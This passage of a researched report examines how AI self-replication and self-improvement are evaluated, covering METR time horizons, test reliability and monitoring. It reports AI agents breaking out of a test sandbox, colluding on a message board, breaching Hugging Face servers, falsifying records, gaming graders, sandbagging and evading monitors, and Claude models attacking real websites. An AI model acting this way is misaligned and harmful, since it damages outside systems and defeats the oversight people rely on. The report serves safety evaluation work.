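The first step is to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more chips. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain. At double the pace, the gain in a year is 81-fold. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years. So algorithms must advance three times as fast to make overall progress twice as fast. Cotra estimates this multiple at about 2.5 to 3, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

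Finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and this computing power grows no faster than before, research effort rises with the square root of labour. Advancing two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour.

Finally, faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. After months at the higher pace, each further advance takes more work, and Cotra guesses that researchers now need to do everything around ten times faster. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because large teams waste effort on coordination.

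Cotra notes that this closely matches the figure of 12 that staff report. The agreement is encouraging but not strong evidence, because small changes to the assumptions change the answer a lot. If labour counted for one-third of research effort and experiments for two-thirds, a threefold advance would need 27 times as much labour (3³) instead of 9.

The assumption about substitution matters even more. If the elasticity between thinking and experiments is 2, about 6 times the labour would triple research effort, but if it is 0.5, effort could never more than double, however much labour was added. If METR is right that progress has doubled, and that the main reason is AI and not computing power, a severe shortage of experiments can't have been limiting Anthropic's research over the past year. METR's conclusion may be better evidence about substitution than the old spending data that economists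 have had to use, although much of the case for it is redacted.

### What companies could measure

Surveys and code counts are popular partly because companies already have them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) sets out a broader list of 14 metrics for tracking how far companies have automated AI research, how this affects the pace of progress, and whether people can still oversee the work. The table shows the main metrics and the paper's estimate of how much effort each would take a company.

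| Metric | What it could show | Effort |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI research ability | Whether models could do the work | Low |
| Controlled trials comparing people and AI | The same, with better evidence of cause | High |
| Staff surveys | How much faster people think they work | Low |
| Researchers' use of time | Which work people still do | Moderate |
| Number of researchers | Whether AI is replacing staff | Low |
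| Distribution of computing power | What the company spends its chips on | Low |
| Capital's share of research spending | Whether money is moving from salaries to computing | Low |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | How much people have handed over | Low |
| Lists of AI permissions | What AI systems are allowed to do | Low |
| Incidents of AI subversion | Whether AI systems work against their overseers | Moderate |
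| Reviews of past oversight | Which errors people missed | Highest |

Chan and colleagues stress that no single metric is reliable and that the metrics are most useful in combination. Capital's share of spending, for example, would rise if AI systems replaced researchers, but also if chips became more expensive. The two cases would be easier to tell apart if a company also published its headcount and how it used its chips. Similarly, AI making more high-stakes decisions is much more worrying if reviewers are also finding more defects in AI-written work.

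Several of the metrics concern what Chan and colleagues call the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation can narrow the gap because AI systems leave detailed logs and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff would not accept. It can also widen the gap because AI systems produce far more work to check. If engineers add eight times as much code and people can read only as much as before, the share they read will fall to an eighth of what it was. AI reviewers can check some of the rest. Anthropic found that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website.

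A progress multiplier doesn't measure this side of automation or show whether safety research is keeping up. Chan and colleagues suspect that safety research may be harder to accelerate because its results are harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide misbehaviour. They therefore recommend that companies compare how much AI speeds up their safety and capabilities teams.

Companies have good reasons not to publish some of these figures, as Anthropic's redactions suggest. Chan and colleagues propose that governments collect the sensitive figures in confidence and perhaps release industry-wide totals, while outside auditors see the details. METR's assessment came close to such an audit, but Anthropic controlled its scope. According to Bot Mutiny, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety midway through the assessment, before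 METR had reached any conclusion. Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of computing power as one of the easier things for a company to track.

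## Why are the two abilities tested differently?

A test of self-proliferation has a yes-or-no result, while self-improvement is a matter of degree and takes time to show. In a test by Air and colleagues, a model copied itself to three more machines in less than three hours, and the researchers could check directly that each copy worked. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic estimating how much faster Anthropic's research was going, and the estimate was still very uncertain.

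| | Self-proliferation | Self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Success | An event: a working copy runs on a new machine | A rate: research or AI progress goes faster |
| Comparison | None, or the tools an attacker already has | An earlier pace, an older model or a human team |
| Outside factors | Defences, money, available GPUs | Computing power for experiments, colleagues |
| Length of a test | Usually hours, at most about a week | Days for a research task, months for a company |
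| Who has the evidence | Anyone with an open-weight model and a few servers | Mostly the AI companies |
| Harm a test could do | A copy could escape | It could produce a more capable system or help rivals |

### How the tests compare

One working replica proves that a model can replicate under the test's conditions, but failed runs are much weaker evidence that it can't. GPT-5 failed in all 47 of the Palisade runs that it didn't refuse, but a model that succeeds 6.2 percent of the time would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of failing 47 runs in a row.

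A single run can't show a rate of progress. Suppose models normally gain one point a month on some index, and individual models scatter about three points around the trend. After a month, a company that has doubled its pace is one point ahead of where it would have been, and the scatter hides the difference. After six months it is six points ahead, which is hard to miss, but by then it has done six months of faster research.

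The distinction between events and rates is not perfectly clean. Replacing a company's whole research staff would be a kind of event, and whether replicas keep spreading depends on a rate, their reproduction number. But that number has a natural threshold at 1. Anthropic had to choose double the old pace of research as a threshold because there is no comparable reason for danger to begin there.

A replication test can show that a copy exists without a comparison group. CSIS argues that evaluators should still ask what a model adds to the tools an attacker already has. Ordinary computer worms have copied themselves for decades, so by that standard the new abilities of Palisade's agents were finding the flaw themselves and working out how to install a large model on each machine.

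Measuring improvement requires a comparison, and good comparisons are getting harder to find. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some developers declined to join its trial of AI assistance, or kept certain work out of it, because they expected AI to speed that work up. This probably made the measured speedup too small. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids the problem by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants to Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

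That figure leaves out any speedup Opus 4.6 already provided. If Opus 4.6 had made people 1.5 times faster than working without AI, and the two speedups multiply, the full speedup would be 2.7 times. The pilot also covers the kind of work where AI already does best, because a script's running time is easy to measure.

Both kinds of result depend partly on conditions outside the model. If somebody fixes the flaw in Palisade's target, the same Opus 4.6 will replicate less often, and a laboratory that doubles its supply of chips may progress faster with the same models. A laboratory can count its own chips and researchers, but the machines that a replica might take over belong to many different owners, so evaluators can only guess how well protected a typical one is.

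Replication tests are short enough to run before every release. A full test of recursive self-improvement in frontier models would take as long as developing a model, because each round produces a new model. Evaluators can shorten the test by using small models or harnesses, as the Weco AI and RSI Arena experiments did, but the results may not apply to a laboratory's own models.

Outsiders can also repeat most replication tests, since the groups at Fudan and Palisade used open-weight models. The main exception is testing whether a closed model could get its own weights out of its developer's systems, which requires the developer's cooperation. Most of the best evidence about the pace of research is private, and public evidence has been a poor guide. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team did not expect a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt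 had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena the unredacted assessment.

The dangers of testing also differ. A replication test is most dangerous when the AI system succeeds, because a replica that escaped the test network would be the outcome evaluators feared. CSIS concludes that safe tests cannot fully reproduce the most sensitive real systems and that, after recent containment failures, evaluators should not try to reproduce them. When a system succeeds at an improvement test, the harm is slower. The developer has a commercial reason to keep the more capable system that results, and a published account of how it was built could help competitors build another.

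### Cases on the border

An agent could break into a machine and train a better model there instead of installing its own weights. Strictly speaking, this would not be replication, because the successor is not a copy. The agent would fail a test like Fudan's, which required a working copy of the whole system. Palisade's final milestone was an answer from a model on the new machine, and Air and colleagues accepted a Qwen model installed by Claude, so a version of their test could detect the successor, but it would not show that the successor was better. The developer's own progress figures would probably not reflect the training, because it took place on somebody else's hardware.

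A replication test is therefore the better choice here, provided evaluators count any capable system the agent sets up, much as the Beijing red line does. Defenders would have more time if the agent trained a new model instead of copying itself. Even Hintze's very small "child" model took days of GPU time to train, whereas Palisade's agents could install a copy within an hour.

If an agent improved its harness and copied only the harness to a new machine, replication tests would give different results. The agent would fail Palisade's test, because no model would be running on the new machine. SOCK would count the copy, and so would the worm experiment, where most replicas were harnesses that called a shared model. A test like Weco AI's, which holds the model fixed and compares harnesses, would detect the improvement but not where the new harness was running. Evaluators would need both kinds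 of test to detect both the improvement and the copying.

A company can cut off a harness that works only with its model by closing the account, but a harness that works with several models can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model. The improvement might well survive the switch, since some of the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains carried over to other models.

No replication test would flag a company that runs thousands of authorized copies of its own model, and none should, because no agent has obtained anything it wasn't given. A research benchmark that runs one copy at a time would also miss what the copies achieve together, which only a measure of the whole company's pace includes. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, estimates that companies can use something like 10,000 times as much computing power with their own models as the public can. This case already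 exists, and it may be the most important of the three. Copies inside a company already have the chips and electricity that an escaped agent would have to buy or steal, so if they turned against their developer, they would be a large population from the start.

### METR's time horizon

Evaluators could avoid some of this sorting if one general measure of autonomy covered both abilities. The best-known candidate is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long they take, then runs an agent six times on each task. It fits a curve to the results, which can be written as

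*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *P* is the chance that the agent succeeds, *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the horizon, and *k* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the agent succeeds half the time. With *k* = 1, it succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks a quarter as long.

The horizon is measured by how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster, so it does not show how long an agent can work unattended. A 50 percent success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely between them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. With ten attempts at each task, it would therefore solve about two-thirds of them at least once, compared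 with 99.9 percent if every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success.

| Model | When METR added it | Horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 h | 8.5 to 55 h |

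The interval for Opus 4.5 comes from METR (2026), and the figures for Opus 4.6 come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). In January, Cotra guessed that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within two months, she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative.

The top of the range is very uncertain. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks used for these figures, and few of those tasks are that long. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. The measured horizons could be too high or too low. METR (2026) calculated that correcting for uncertain task lengths might cut the best models' horizons by about 30 percent, though it could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check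 of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent. For a 16-hour estimate, the first correction alone gives about 11 hours, and the second alone gives 20 to 24.

The trend is more reliable than any single value. METR found that horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and this doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in all of ErnestScribbler's variations. But Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

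In November, METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

### Could one measure replace both tests?

The case for a single measure is that replication and AI research draw on much the same skills. Both require an agent to write code, run software on unfamiliar machines and recover from errors. Pan and colleagues found that replication rose with general benchmark scores. The Palisade results fit this pattern, with GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 ranking in the same order by replication rate and by time horizon. METR's November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1 assessed self-improvement, rogue replication and sabotage together, according to *METR's Time Horizon Metric Reveals AI's Exponential Task Gains*, an online summary.

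However, only three models were tested, all against the same easy targets. The machines in METR's time-horizon tasks are also undefended. A firewall or an alert administrator could stop a model with a 16-hour horizon, but a much weaker model can copy itself if given a login. METR also found that the horizon is 40 to 100 times shorter for visual tasks on a computer than for software tasks, and replication can require both kinds of work, for instance when a cloud provider asks for an identity document.

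In AI research, models are weakest at judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful, Newsroom America reported. Newer models such as Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so the weakness may not last. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that top Epoch's capabilities index.

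The gap may be much larger inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the same models' horizons inferred from benchmark scores with those from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own work. At 80 percent success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because Naam converted scores on Epoch's index into horizons, and because some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible, an objection he addresses. But even ratios a tenth as large would matter a great deal for predicting how much research a model could take over.

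The two abilities also call for different levels of reliability. An attacker who can retry freely may need only a 10 percent success rate, since ten independent attempts then have a 65 percent chance of at least one success. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if a model succeeds at least 98 percent of the time, because people can't easily check the results. With a 16-hour horizon and *k* = 1, the curve gives a 10 percent success rate on tasks of 144 hours and 98 percent on tasks of about 20 minutes. Both figures are extrapolations well beyond what METR can measure. METR estimates that measuring even a 99 percent horizon would require around 300 varied tasks in each band of task lengths.

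Estimating a research speedup from a horizon requires even more data. According to METR, evaluators would have to record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking the output and doing the remaining work themselves. Doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways.

A time-horizon evaluation is still useful for deciding which frontier models to test more closely. It involves about a thousand runs, which could in theory finish in a day but usually take one to two weeks because equipment breaks and people have to check for cheating. But it would be a mistake to choose models for replication tests by horizon alone, because even Qwen2.5 14B, a small model that anyone can download, sometimes copied itself in the Fudan study.

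## Can the results be trusted, and are the tests safe to run?

A model may fail a test of replication or AI research because it lacks the ability, or because it had a poor harness, refused the task, recognised the test or underperformed on purpose. The better evaluators can rule out these other causes, the stronger the evidence that the model lacks the ability.

### What a failed test proves

Suppose evaluators think there is an even chance that a model can copy itself. If it can't, it will fail the test. If it can, it will still fail with probability *m*. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is

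*m* / (1 + *m*)

With *m* = 0.5, the chance that the model has the ability is 33 percent after one failed run. Ten failed runs reduce it to about 0.1 percent, but only if the failures are independent. A model that refuses or recognises the test may do so every time. If there is a 20 percent chance that something blocks a capable model in every run, the chance that the model has the ability stays above 0.2/1.2, or about 17 percent, however often evaluators repeat the test, so they have to look for each cause directly.

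Weak elicitation is the easiest cause to look for, because evaluators can try a better harness or a larger budget and see whether the score rises. In its cybersecurity tests, OpenAI let some agents reason far longer than its products allow, to measure the agents' maximum ability. If scores are still rising at the largest budget, the test hasn't measured that maximum. Short investigations may likewise have lowered Claude Mythos 5.1's score on Anthropic's CoBench.

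Refusals are usually visible, so evaluators can count them or test a version of the model with fewer safeguards. The choice of version matters a great deal. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 differs from Mythos 5.1 in having extra safeguards, which pass risky cybersecurity requests to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable scored almost the same as Opus 4.8 on such tasks, so an outside group with access only to Fable would mostly have measured the weaker model.

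Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is harder to detect. Evaluators search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Researchers with access to the weights can also look for signs of awareness in its internal activity. Anthropic found unstated awareness in Mythos 5.1, as it had in other recent models. OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness.

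A model that recognises a capability test may still do its best, but one that recognises a propensity test may behave better than it would if it thought its actions were real, which can ruin the test. OpenAI built a propensity test from its hardest cybersecurity tasks by adding decoy systems that the model was not supposed to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, targeted the decoys in 56 percent of tests and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra may be better behaved or better at spotting decoys. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) gives some support to the first explanation. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, a much smaller improvement than the fall from 56 percent to zero in the decoy test.

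Deliberate underperformance, often called sandbagging, would matter most near a capability threshold, where a low score could let a model avoid further restrictions. To detect it, evaluators can look for suspicious gaps between results on related tasks, or read the model's reasoning. They can also tell a model to underperform and see whether their monitors notice. This tests the monitors, not whether the model would underperform without being told to. When OpenAI tried this with GPT-6 Astra, the underperformance went undetected. The model was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating information in its reasoning.

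OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Anthropic saw very little sandbagging by Mythos 5.1, but found that the model controlled its written reasoning more reliably than earlier models did. In one test of whether a model can complete a side task without a monitor noticing, Mythos 5.1 scored 22 percent without extended reasoning and 14 percent with it, both new highs. In another, it scored 25 percent, down from 29 percent for an earlier model. As models get better at concealment, finding little sandbagging becomes weaker evidence that they rarely do it.

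An agent sometimes fails a task because the task is impossible. ExploitGym is a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent must use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs can't be exploited in the required way. If 35 percent of the tasks are impossible, a model that passes 52 percent of all tasks has solved 80 percent of the possible ones.

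### When a pass overstates ability

Models can do well on a test because they have trained on something similar. METR cautioned that Mythos 5.1 may have trained on tasks like its Budget NanoGPT Speedrun. The model's speedups are real, but that possibility makes them weaker evidence of how it would do on an unfamiliar research problem.

The most direct check is to use new tasks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, another cybersecurity benchmark, but OpenAI worried that material from the test had leaked into the model's training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that became public between June and August 2026. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol and found two previously unknown flaws, so leaked answers can't explain its whole lead. New tasks exclude memorised answers, but a model may still have practised the same kind of work.

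A model can also exploit the grader. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to read the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. Training then reinforced the behaviour. Anthropic audited its training environments for computer use and found that around half rewarded such shortcuts or left them available. The environments had seemed sound because earlier models could not find the shortcuts. Evaluators therefore have to recheck a grader with each stronger model, even if the test has not changed.

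ExploitGym's grader had a similar weakness. Within hours, OpenAI's agents worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without exploiting the target program. They didn't submit the flags straight away because the published version of the benchmark also checks how an agent obtained the flag, although OpenAI's version did not. An agent could have received full marks for a task that no model can solve, and those marks would have counted as skill at exploiting software.

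Impossible tasks are useful because a pass proves that the agent cheated or that the task was actually possible. But they also push agents to look for other ways to succeed, as OpenAI found in July. Even when an agent doesn't cheat, a pass can overstate its ability if the test is too simple. For example, the targets in Palisade's replication test had no firewall or intrusion detection.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

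On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began a new round of ExploitGym tests with tens of thousands of agents. It had switched off some safeguards so they would not lower the scores. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other, but they could all reach an internal service that supplied software packages. From 8 July, agents used this service to leave each other messages and exploited unknown flaws in it to reach the internet.

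METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board.

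The agents shared what they learned and divided up the work. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their runs but could give the group information. METR thinks the group reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran.

On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login details on the public internet. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack, including over 90 percent of the 533 already established on the board. They joined despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. A few refused, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that called the activity "clearly unethical". By 13 July the agents had run commands on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained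 administrator-level access to one of Hugging Face's computing clusters. The Record reported that Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed the incident, it wrote that the models had been looking for test solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked, since many already had their flags and needed to make them look legitimate. Either way, the attack arose from the test the agents had been given. But an agent that ruins its own run to help others is not just trying to pass its own test, and OpenAI had not asked for that behaviour.

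The incident also wasn't self-proliferation, although the agents did some of what that would require. The table compares their actions with RepliBench's four domains.

| Domain | What the agents did in July |
|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | OpenAI describes no copying of a model's own weights |
| Obtaining resources | Took over an outside customer's rented computing environment and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers |
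| Replicating onto compute | OpenAI describes no model installed on the new machines |
| Persistence | Created administrator accounts on OpenAI's package service and left keys that later agents reused |

OpenAI doesn't expressly rule out that an agent copied its own weights. METR's investigation can't show whether this happened, because it didn't cover the extent of the security breach or anything after 13 July, and agents gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters on 19 July. OpenAI later shut down the main model involved, encrypted its weights and restricted access to them.

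The agents' dependence on OpenAI's computers helped to end the attack. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the 11 that METR ranked as the main coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended their runs. Activity then fell sharply. Self-contained replicas on other machines could have carried on. The agents' notes and tools remained, however. A week later, agents running on a different model found a key and code left by the earlier ones, and used them to regain administrator access to the package service.

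A model's behaviour with safeguards off is also a poor guide to its behaviour in a product. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacked outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tests, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and harness used in ChatGPT. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but it doesn't make the tests safer for people who have to run them without those protections.

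Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI reviewing about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long. They had to leave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, at a cost of about $400,000 in free credits. The copies made errors and sometimes described misconduct too charitably, and METR couldn't rule out that they lied. Agents had falsified records in at least 7 percent of the transcripts. All the cases METR found were small trials meant to fool the automated grader, but more extensive falsification would have been harder to find. Evaluators mainly check a suspicious pass by reading its transcript, and falsified records could make that check unreliable.

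OpenAI also missed several warnings. In late May, a team saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and decided they didn't need to stop it. The agents overloaded the package service on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and resumed testing on 7 July, before its leaders understood how much the agents were communicating.

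### Claude on the open internet

On 23 July, after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own transcripts and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. It found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had gained access to real systems. The models were running without the usual monitoring and filters but still had their safety training.

These models reached the internet because of a mistake in a test environment built by an outside partner, not because they broke out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was online. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that an unreleased research model couldn't reach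 its intended target, scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the account it had entered as unrelated to the exercise.

Here models did harm after being told that nothing around them was real, whereas the usual worry about evaluation awareness is that a model will behave well because it knows it is in a test. Better labelling might not have prevented the harm. In a separate test in July, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions against a real software project. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much their behaviour has improved.

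eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reported that Anthropic blamed both poor operational security and the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and strengthened its defences, but the problem went beyond cybersecurity tests. On 9 October it reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

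### Realism against containment

Evaluators want realistic tests because simple ones leave out obstacles and models may recognise an artificial setting. But each realistic feature can give an agent a way out of the test environment. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they got out through a service for installing software.

The test runs that come closest to measuring a model's maximum ability are also the most likely to escape control. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer it let them reason. If evaluators rely on a model's ordinary good behaviour to contain it, they can't also remove the model's safeguards to get a better measurement.

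Stricter isolation is the obvious response. OpenAI removed the package service from the environment it used for the tests. It now bars high-risk work from reaching the internet, directly or through other services, and enforces this with two independent layers of network controls. The drawback is that evaluators must simulate steps such as earning money or renting a server, as RepliBench does, and the simulation's accuracy depends on how well they guess what real companies would do.

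Monitoring reduces realism less, because a monitor can watch an agent without changing what it can do. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' reasoning in every evaluation that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI calculates that this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, GPT-6 Astra has evaded such monitors when told to, so monitoring can't be the only barrier.

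CSIS recommends that the US Congress fund secure cyber ranges, which are isolated networks for practising attacks, and access for independent evaluators. Such ranges would suit replication tests because a working replica is informative even on an isolated network. Researchers can also estimate separately, without releasing an agent, how many real machines are badly protected. Isolation is a bigger problem for propensity tests, because their results depend on whether the model believes its actions have real effects.

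## How would a system that can do both be assessed?

A system that can both copy and improve itself could be dangerous even if separate tests of each ability gave reassuring results, because each copy might be better at copying than its parent. Evaluators have tested the two abilities side by side, but nobody seems to have published a test that requires a capable model to use both in one run.

Version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published by Shanghai AI Laboratory in February 2026, has one chapter on "uncontrolled AI R&D" and another on self-replication. The new experiments in the R&D chapter mainly test whether agents become less safe as they collect memories and tools. The chapter doesn't measure how well models do research. In one experiment, agents handled requests with or without a store of past exchanges that had received good feedback. With the store,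 GPT-5.2 gave unsafe answers in all the customer-service cases, up from none, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave none in any of the four fields tested. Some agents had learned to offer unauthorised refunds.

In the replication chapter, 21 older model variants had to keep a service running on a cluster that kept removing instances, as in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Mistral Small 3.1 made copies in every trial but never set up a separate deployment out of reach of the removals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set one up in 70 percent of trials. The test did not require any agent to improve itself before copying. Only Qwen3-32B took part in the new experiments of both chapters, so readers can't compare the two sets of results model by model.

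From the start, evaluators were concerned about systems that could both improve and copy themselves. Pan and colleagues describe the version of this threat that Google DeepMind and others proposed in 2023 as a loop in which an AI system earns money, acquires resources, copies itself, improves itself and then earns more. Google DeepMind's tests split this loop into separate tasks, such as installing a small model on a rented machine or writing a simple worm.

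Two works from autumn 2026 come closer to a joint assessment, although neither tests a capable model. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators examine a system's current state, each update it accepts, how it changes over many updates, and the lineage of systems that inherit from it. *Evolutionary AI Control* (Cadotte, 2026) proves results about populations of agents that reproduce and change, and checks some of these results in simulations.

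### How each ability could strengthen the other

Copies of an AI system can do research for it. Weco AI's research agent kept seven of the 99 changes it proposed, or about one in 14. At that rate, an agent would need about 14 attempts to find one useful change, and 14 copies could make those attempts at the same time and share the result.

More copies don't bring proportionally more progress. Chen and colleagues cite an analysis of 34 ways of using extra computing power to improve a model's answers, in which the largest gain was 7.1 percentage points for about 20 times the computing power. Methods that used several agents kept improving after simpler ones had levelled off. The analysis covers answering questions rather than doing research, so it is only a rough guide to what a group of replicas could achieve.

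Improvement can also make copying more likely to succeed. Between Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6, the success rate in Palisade's replication test, excluding refusals, rose from 6 to 81 percent. Anthropic made those improvements, but a replica that fixed its own installation errors and passed on the fix would have a similar effect on a smaller scale. It could also learn to avoid detection for longer, which would give it more time, or to run on cheaper hardware, which would give it more targets.

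### Why two reassuring results can mislead

Suppose evaluators find that an agent has a reproduction number *R* of 0.8, so each replica leaves fewer than one working replica on average. If nothing changes, the lineage dies out after an average of

1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5

agents, including the original. A separate test finds that the agent can improve itself by about 10 percent per round, with no sign of acceleration. Neither result looks alarming.

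Suppose that every replica makes one such improvement, which raises its *R* a tenth above its parent's. The reproduction number rises from 0.8 to 0.88, 0.97 and then 1.06, passing 1 at the third step. The table shows the average number of agents in each generation, starting from one.

| Generation | Exact copies, with *R* always 0.8 | Improving copies | *R* of the improving copies |
|---|---|---|---|
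| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.51 | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 0.26 | 1.10 | 1.42 |
| 8 | 0.17 | 2.42 | 1.71 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 7.83 | 2.07 |

The average population size falls until the third generation and doesn't return to its starting level until the sixth. An evaluator who counted replicas for only three generations would conclude that the population was dying out.

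About 82 percent of such lineages would die out by chance if each starts from one agent and replicas succeed independently and at a steady rate. But if ten agents escape separately, the probability that at least one lineage survives is 1 − 0.82¹⁰, or about 86 percent. Cadotte describes a related problem that arises even if the agents never improve. If one new agent escapes in every generation and *R* stays at 0.8, the population settles at an average of five. If the number of escapes per generation keeps growing, so does the population, even though every lineage is shrinking.

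Epidemiologists see this pattern in animal diseases that infect people but at first spread poorly between them. Breban and Schneider (2024), in *Emergence failure of early epidemics*, define emergence as the process by which such a pathogen evolves into a mutant that can cause an epidemic. In one simulation in *Epidemic spreading under mutually independent intra- and inter-host pathogen evolution*, a pathogen with a high mutation rate starts with a reproduction number of 0.25 and almost disappears, then mutates enough to spread widely. Its reproduction number had to increase fourfold to reach 1, the threshold for sustained spread, while an agent that starts at 0.8 needs an increase of only 25 percent.

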